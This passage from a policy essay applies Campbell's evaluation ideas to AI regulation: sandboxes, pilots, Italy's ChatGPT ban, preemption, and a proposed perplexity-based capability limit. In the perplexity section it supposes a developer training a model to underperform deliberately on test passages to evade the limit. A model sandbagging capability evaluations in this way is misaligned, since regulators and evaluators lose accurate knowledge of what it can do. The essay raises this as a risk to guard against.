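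Experiments on AI systems themselves have run into the same difficulty. In February 2026, METR published one researcher's lessons from a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial, and the whole project took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of every model is hardly feasible. The researcher suggested running trials about twice a year instead and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies can run on each new model.

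A six-month trial of a rule would fit that schedule, but businesses, like the New Jersey families, may respond differently to a rule they know will end. Abramowicz and colleagues wanted to suspend parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, for a random selection of companies. They thought the trial might have to last several years, because no company would dismantle its financial controls if it might soon have to rebuild them. An AI developer might likewise put up with a six-month rule when a permanent one would lead it to redesign its product.

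A government could run a series of short trials and update the rule after each one. It could also move participants toward the better rule as results came in, as Google's software does when it shows the more successful of two advertisements more often. Either approach would produce usable results sooner but would not show how companies adapt to a rule over several years. A longer trial could show that, but the technology would have changed by the time it did.

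### Harms that a government cannot undo

Campbell's method also requires that a society survive its failed policies. He wrote in 1971 that his proposals presupposed a stable society with stable record-keeping, and that each experiment had to be too small to change that society fundamentally. Under those conditions, a government can compare the present with the past and move on to Policy B when Policy A fails. A catastrophe under Policy A may leave nobody able to try Policy B.

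A trial might give no warning of such an outcome. Casper and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986. The same thing could happen with a permissive AI rule. Suppose that the rule creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Then

chance that a five-year trial ends without a catastrophe = 0.99⁵ = about 95%.

In a trial, the looser rule would almost certainly look safe. A control group would help little, because it would probably record no catastrophes either. If a catastrophe did happen and its harm spread around the world, it would also reach the places that had kept the stricter rule.

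Supporters of experiments can reply that a small, temporary trial is less dangerous than the usual practice of changing the law for everyone indefinitely. For this reason, Abramowicz and colleagues would require less evidence for a trial than for a permanent law. They would also end the trial early if one rule was clearly worse. The researcher writing for METR similarly argues that a company that keeps control of its AI model after release can tighten the safeguards once a trial reveals a danger, and that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

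This is a good reply for harms that appear quickly and grow with the number of people exposed, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It fails when a company lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because the company cannot recall the copies. A small trial would also miss harms that arise only when almost everyone uses a system. And if a harm would be intolerable even once, limiting the trial to a few months makes it less likely but no less severe.

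However, the objection applies much more to trials that relax a safeguard than to trials that add one. A government can usually repeal a safeguard that turns out to be useless, although people will have lost some of the benefits of AI in the meantime. Campbell's warning about delay also allows a government to adopt a safeguard against catastrophe without any trial. Officials would then have to rely on technical analysis, forecasts and near misses, since they could learn almost nothing from counting catastrophes.

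### Experiments that outlast their purpose

Reversing a policy can be hard even when the harm is not permanent. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* (2026), the economist Scott Wallsten argues that experiments create constituencies faster than they create evidence. Companies start investing and building compliance systems as soon as an experiment begins. The evidence takes much longer and is usually open to dispute. By the time it arrives, an organized group stands to lose if the government changes course. Wallsten, who has advocated policy experiments himself, does not mention Campbell, but his argument extends the overadvocacy trap from the officials who promised that a policy would work to the businesses that have invested in it.

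His main example is a band of American radio spectrum that federal agencies, including the Defense Department, did not want to give up. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to let commercial users share it. Federal users would have first priority, then companies that bought licenses at auction, then everyone else. Cellular companies wanted longer, renewable licenses, while cable companies favored the FCC's plan for small networks. Calling the scheme an experiment helped it go ahead despite this disagreement, and one commissioner said that the FCC could change it if it did not meet expectations.

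The FCC did change it in 2018, making the license areas larger and the terms longer. Wallsten attributes these changes to bargaining among the interested groups, not to anything the experiment had shown. More than a decade of experience has established that sharing works technically and causes little interference. But at a panel in February 2026, the two sides could not agree on how to measure success, and companies that had invested under the existing rules were warning the FCC not to change them.

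This is only one case, and Wallsten himself describes it as unusually clear. The FCC had neither a comparison group nor an agreed measure of success, so in Campbell's terms it had started a new program without arranging to test it. The case is better evidence of what happens when officials use the word "experiment" loosely than of what would happen in a properly designed trial.

Some experiments do end. At the end of 2025, Texas closed a trial of coordinated care for people enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs, and moved them to other coverage. The US Patent and Trademark Office let a pilot program expire in December 2024 because of its costs, after extending it repeatedly since 2013. Wallsten argues that Texas could end its trial because it gave beneficiaries an alternative, and that the patent program ended because it never gained supporters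 strong enough to save it. The Texas solution resembles Campbell's idea of letting the staff of a failed program move to another with the same goal.

Wallsten would like governments to commit themselves before constituencies form by deciding what result should end the program, how it would wind down and who would bear the burden of proof. He expects a program to continue if ending it requires somebody to prove that it has failed. But he doubts that governments can make such commitments credible. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as success, and they often settle for an experiment because they cannot agree.

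Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, in *Randomizing Regulation*, are more hopeful, because rival camps may accept a trial when each expects the results to prove it right. In their longer article, they suggest a law that changes automatically according to the trial's outcome. Legislators could still reverse the change, but only by passing a new law, which would make it harder for a constituency to keep a failed program alive by blocking a vote.

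An automatic rule would also give companies a strong incentive to manipulate the numbers that trigger it. Abramowicz and colleagues accept that the test of success would probably have to be simple, perhaps a comparison of one, two or three variables, so companies would know exactly which figures to improve. Abramowicz and colleagues worry less about manipulation when a trial includes many businesses, because each has little influence on the result. The SEC had about 3,000 stocks to work with, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so any one of them could change the outcome of a trial by changing its own behavior.

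## AI rules and trials judged by Campbell's standards

Governments already test AI products, and sometimes AI rules, but few of these trials are experiments in Campbell's sense. Four questions help show what each trial can establish: Does it test a product or a rule? What is the comparison? Who measures the results? What result would lead the government to change the rule?

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

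The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. A company and a national authority agree on a plan, and the company then develops or tests its system under the authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. The plan may include trials in real-world conditions. The company remains liable for any harm it causes, but authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Afterwards the authority reports on the results, and the company can use the report to help show that it complies with the Act.

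These sandboxes mainly test products. The Act's requirements stay in force, so officials learn whether a company can meet them, but not whether meeting them makes anyone safer. The design has no comparison group, and the company and its supervisor produce the evidence together. National authorities must report every year on what they have learned and may recommend changes to the Act, but the EU does not have to change it in response to any particular result.

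Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's researchers showing that only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems that the office supervises, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Smaller companies would get priority there. Draft rules that the Commission put out for consultation in late 2025 would also let them enter the national sandboxes for free, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*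 (2025).

The uneven start has accidentally created a staged introduction. A researcher could compare AI companies in Spain with similar companies in countries that still have no sandbox. But the countries that moved first probably differ from the rest, perhaps in having more capable regulators or a larger AI industry. Spain's sandbox had also hosted only 12 high-risk systems, too few to show an average effect on a country's companies. Choosing the order by lot would have made the early starters comparable with the rest, but the numbers would still have been small.

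On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Such sandboxes can temporarily suspend particular legal requirements, so they could test a rule as well as a product. The recommendation will probably have little effect on the AI Act's own sandboxes, because the Commission intended it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to its press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). It is also not binding, although Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, regards the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

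Two parts of the recommendation come close to what Campbell wanted. Governments should have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, and they should develop joint guidance on how to evaluate the sandboxes themselves. The suggested conditions for taking part also include an exit strategy, but it is for getting the product onto the market, and Campbell would also have wanted a Policy B for the rule.

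### Capital raised in the British financial sandbox

Stronger evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology companies in 2016 and admitted them in rounds of at most a few dozen. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to companies that had not entered. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

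The regulator chose the entrants, so comparing them with other start-ups would partly measure its skill at picking good companies. Because companies entered at different times, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that entered later. The later entrants had passed the same screening, which removes much of the selection bias. Some bias may remain, because a company might apply just when it is preparing to look for investors, and it would then have raised part of the extra money without the sandbox.

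We could learn little about public safety from even a perfect estimate of capital raised. Capital may rise because a regulator's supervision reassures investors, or because relaxed rules let a company pass some of its costs and risks on to customers. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to compare complaints and losses among the companies' customers with those among customers of similar companies outside the sandbox. As Campbell's law would predict, judging a sandbox by capital raised would also give officials a reason to admit companies that were about to find investors anyway.

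In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would create an American sandbox for AI. Companies could apply for two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. Supporters argue that the waivers would free developers from outdated rules and help the United States compete with China, and that reports to Congress would show which rules hindered developers. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen argue that companies would escape protections that people rely on, and that the public would become test subjects.

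Unlike the EU's AI sandboxes, this one would test the rules themselves. But companies would choose which rules to have waived, and those with the most to gain would apply first, so their results would provide little evidence of what would happen if the government repealed a rule for everyone. After ten years of waivers, a company would also have built its business around them. Wallsten expects experiments to become permanent in this way.

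### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a product and a rule together. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

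How much could a clean record at each stage prove? Suppose that reviewers find no serious errors in *n* independent cases. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate that they cannot rule out is the rate *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

after 100 patients: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = about 3%

after 500 patients: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = about 0.6%.

A system that made a serious error with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without one. Its chance of getting through 500 patients without one would be less than 1%, so the second stage is a much harder test. But ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious error. If physicians later checked one case in ten, the AI would have to treat about 30,000 patients to produce that many reviewed cases.

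The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. A physician who sees the AI's choice before deciding may go along with it, and a bad reaction or a missed diagnosis may appear only weeks later. Physicians could guard against the first problem by deciding some cases before seeing the AI's answer. A company's own physician may also be reluctant to call a mistake serious.

These stages do not include a comparison group. Utah would need one to show that the AI's treatment worked as well as a doctor's. People tend to seek help when their skin is at its worst, so regression to the mean would make the AI look more effective than it was, as it did with Governor Ribicoff's speeding crackdown. Utah could avoid this by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or to a doctor and judging both groups' results in the same way.

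The stages are also not a stopping rule, because they depend on how many patients the AI has treated rather than how many errors it has made. Utah may have separately agreed on an error limit with the company, but a limit is convincing only if it exists before the AI treats its first patient. Otherwise, officials who have already announced the pilot can explain away each error as it occurs.

### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

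A government can also test a rule unintentionally if its neighbors do something different. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after changing its privacy controls. People in other European countries could use it throughout, so data from those countries could serve as a control series.

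*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used hourly records from more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare how output changed in Italy and elsewhere in Europe when the ban began. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also used more tools for getting around internet blocks, which probably explains part of the recovery.

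Kreitmeir and Raschky later enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they reported that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The first version had given a very different picture of the ban's effects, which is a good argument for Campbell's view that governments should not treat one analysis of a policy as final.

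The study tested a real rule, had a comparison group and came from researchers who had no part in the decision. But Italy had imposed the ban to protect privacy, and the GitHub records measured only programmers' output, so the study could not show whether the ban had achieved its purpose. Many Italians may also have kept using ChatGPT through the workarounds, so the comparison probably understates the effect of losing it. AI systems now do far more programming than they did in 2023, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

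### What federal preemption would do to comparisons

If Congress overrode state AI laws (federal preemption), it would remove the comparison states that Campbell valued but create one last comparison. States with AI laws would lose them on the same day, while little would change in states without them. If researchers had kept good records for both groups, they could see whether the harms the laws addressed increased where the laws disappeared.

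There are still good reasons to want uniform rules. A small company may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. If a large company redesigns its product to satisfy the strictest state, that state has in effect made law for people who never voted for its lawmakers. People facing the same risk also get different protection depending on where they live.

How much evidence a country would lose by preempting state AI laws depends on what those laws regulate. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so state laws on training produce few differences to study. Laws on how schools, employers or clinics use AI affect people locally, and researchers could learn a good deal about them by comparing states. Preempting only state laws on model development would therefore sacrifice much less evidence than preempting all state AI laws. Congress could also recover some of the lost evidence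 by introducing the national rule in stages, or by applying it only to employers above a fixed size, which would allow a regression discontinuity study.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

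Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity on the same text, so a capability limit would require a developer to show its safeguards before going below a set perplexity.

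Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, such as a program that runs correctly, instead of accurate predictions of text.

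Perplexity misses much, which would be a weakness even if every developer were honest. Gaming the measure would be the kind of corruption Campbell's law predicts. Unlike the contractors in Texarkana, an AI developer would want a worse score, and might train a model to do slightly badly on the test passages while keeping its other skills. The shift toward reinforcement learning matches the other half of the law, which says that a measure distorts the activity it monitors. Models would keep improving at tasks perplexity did not cover, so the limit would change how companies built AI without necessarily slowing its progress.

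These are predictions, since nobody has yet enforced such a limit, and they come from a competitor of OpenAI. But they follow closely from how perplexity works, and some of Campbell's safeguards would help. Outside evaluators could run the test on passages no developer had seen. Rival developers could audit each other's results, as Campbell wanted political parties to audit public records. His advice about statistics that contradict people's experience would apply if users found a new model far more capable than the last, yet its perplexity had hardly changed.

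Adding measures such as METR's time horizons and tests of whether a model can break into computer networks would help cover the skills that perplexity misses. However, Ridgway's objection to multiple measures is stronger here than it was for comparisons of social programs, because a developer's revenue could depend on staying within the limits. Developers would argue over how much each measure should count, and they would need to settle that before any of them came close to a limit.

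### Review clauses in the AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to check once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses (Springlex, *Article 112 Evaluation and review*). By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new areas of high-risk use. A broader evaluation of the Act is due a year later.

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires some evidence of effects, but little that Campbell would have found sufficient. The Commission has to evaluate whether voluntary codes of conduct work, and when it proposes amendments, it must consider how AI affects health, safety and fundamental rights. That evidence could show that a harm was growing, but not whether the Act had reduced it. The article does not require a comparison group or records from before the rules took effect, and no finding would oblige the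 EU to repeal or replace a rule. The Commission also does most of the measuring, although it proposed the law.

The timetable further weakens the first report. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028, but it has not moved the review dates. The Commission will therefore have eight months of experience with the rules on uses when its report is due, and the rules on products will begin that same day.

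So far, the EU has revised the Act mainly in response to practical problems. The organizations writing technical standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), leaving companies without the guidance they needed to comply. The EU gave this as one reason for the delay. It also loosened a requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI, citing companies' experience and data on the burden. Its explanation did not address whether the requirement had led anyone to use AI more safely.

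In the same amendment, the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children, with effect from December 2, 2026. It acted because such systems had spread, without waiting for a trial. Campbell's warning against using evaluation as an excuse for delay supports that choice. The EU could still find out whether the ban works by comparing reports of such images before and after it, and in similar countries without a ban.

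Frequent revision also has drawbacks. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and as less stable for that reason. If the EU changes a rule before anyone has measured its effects, companies face uncertainty and the public doesn't learn whether the rule worked.

The postponement gives the EU a year to collect baseline figures before the high-risk rules apply, such as how often hiring software rejects qualified applicants. The Act's incident reports cannot provide this baseline, because the duty to report covers high-risk systems and most reports will start only when the rules do. Recorded incidents will then probably rise for a while just because companies have started reporting them, as recorded thefts did in Chicago under Orlando Wilson.
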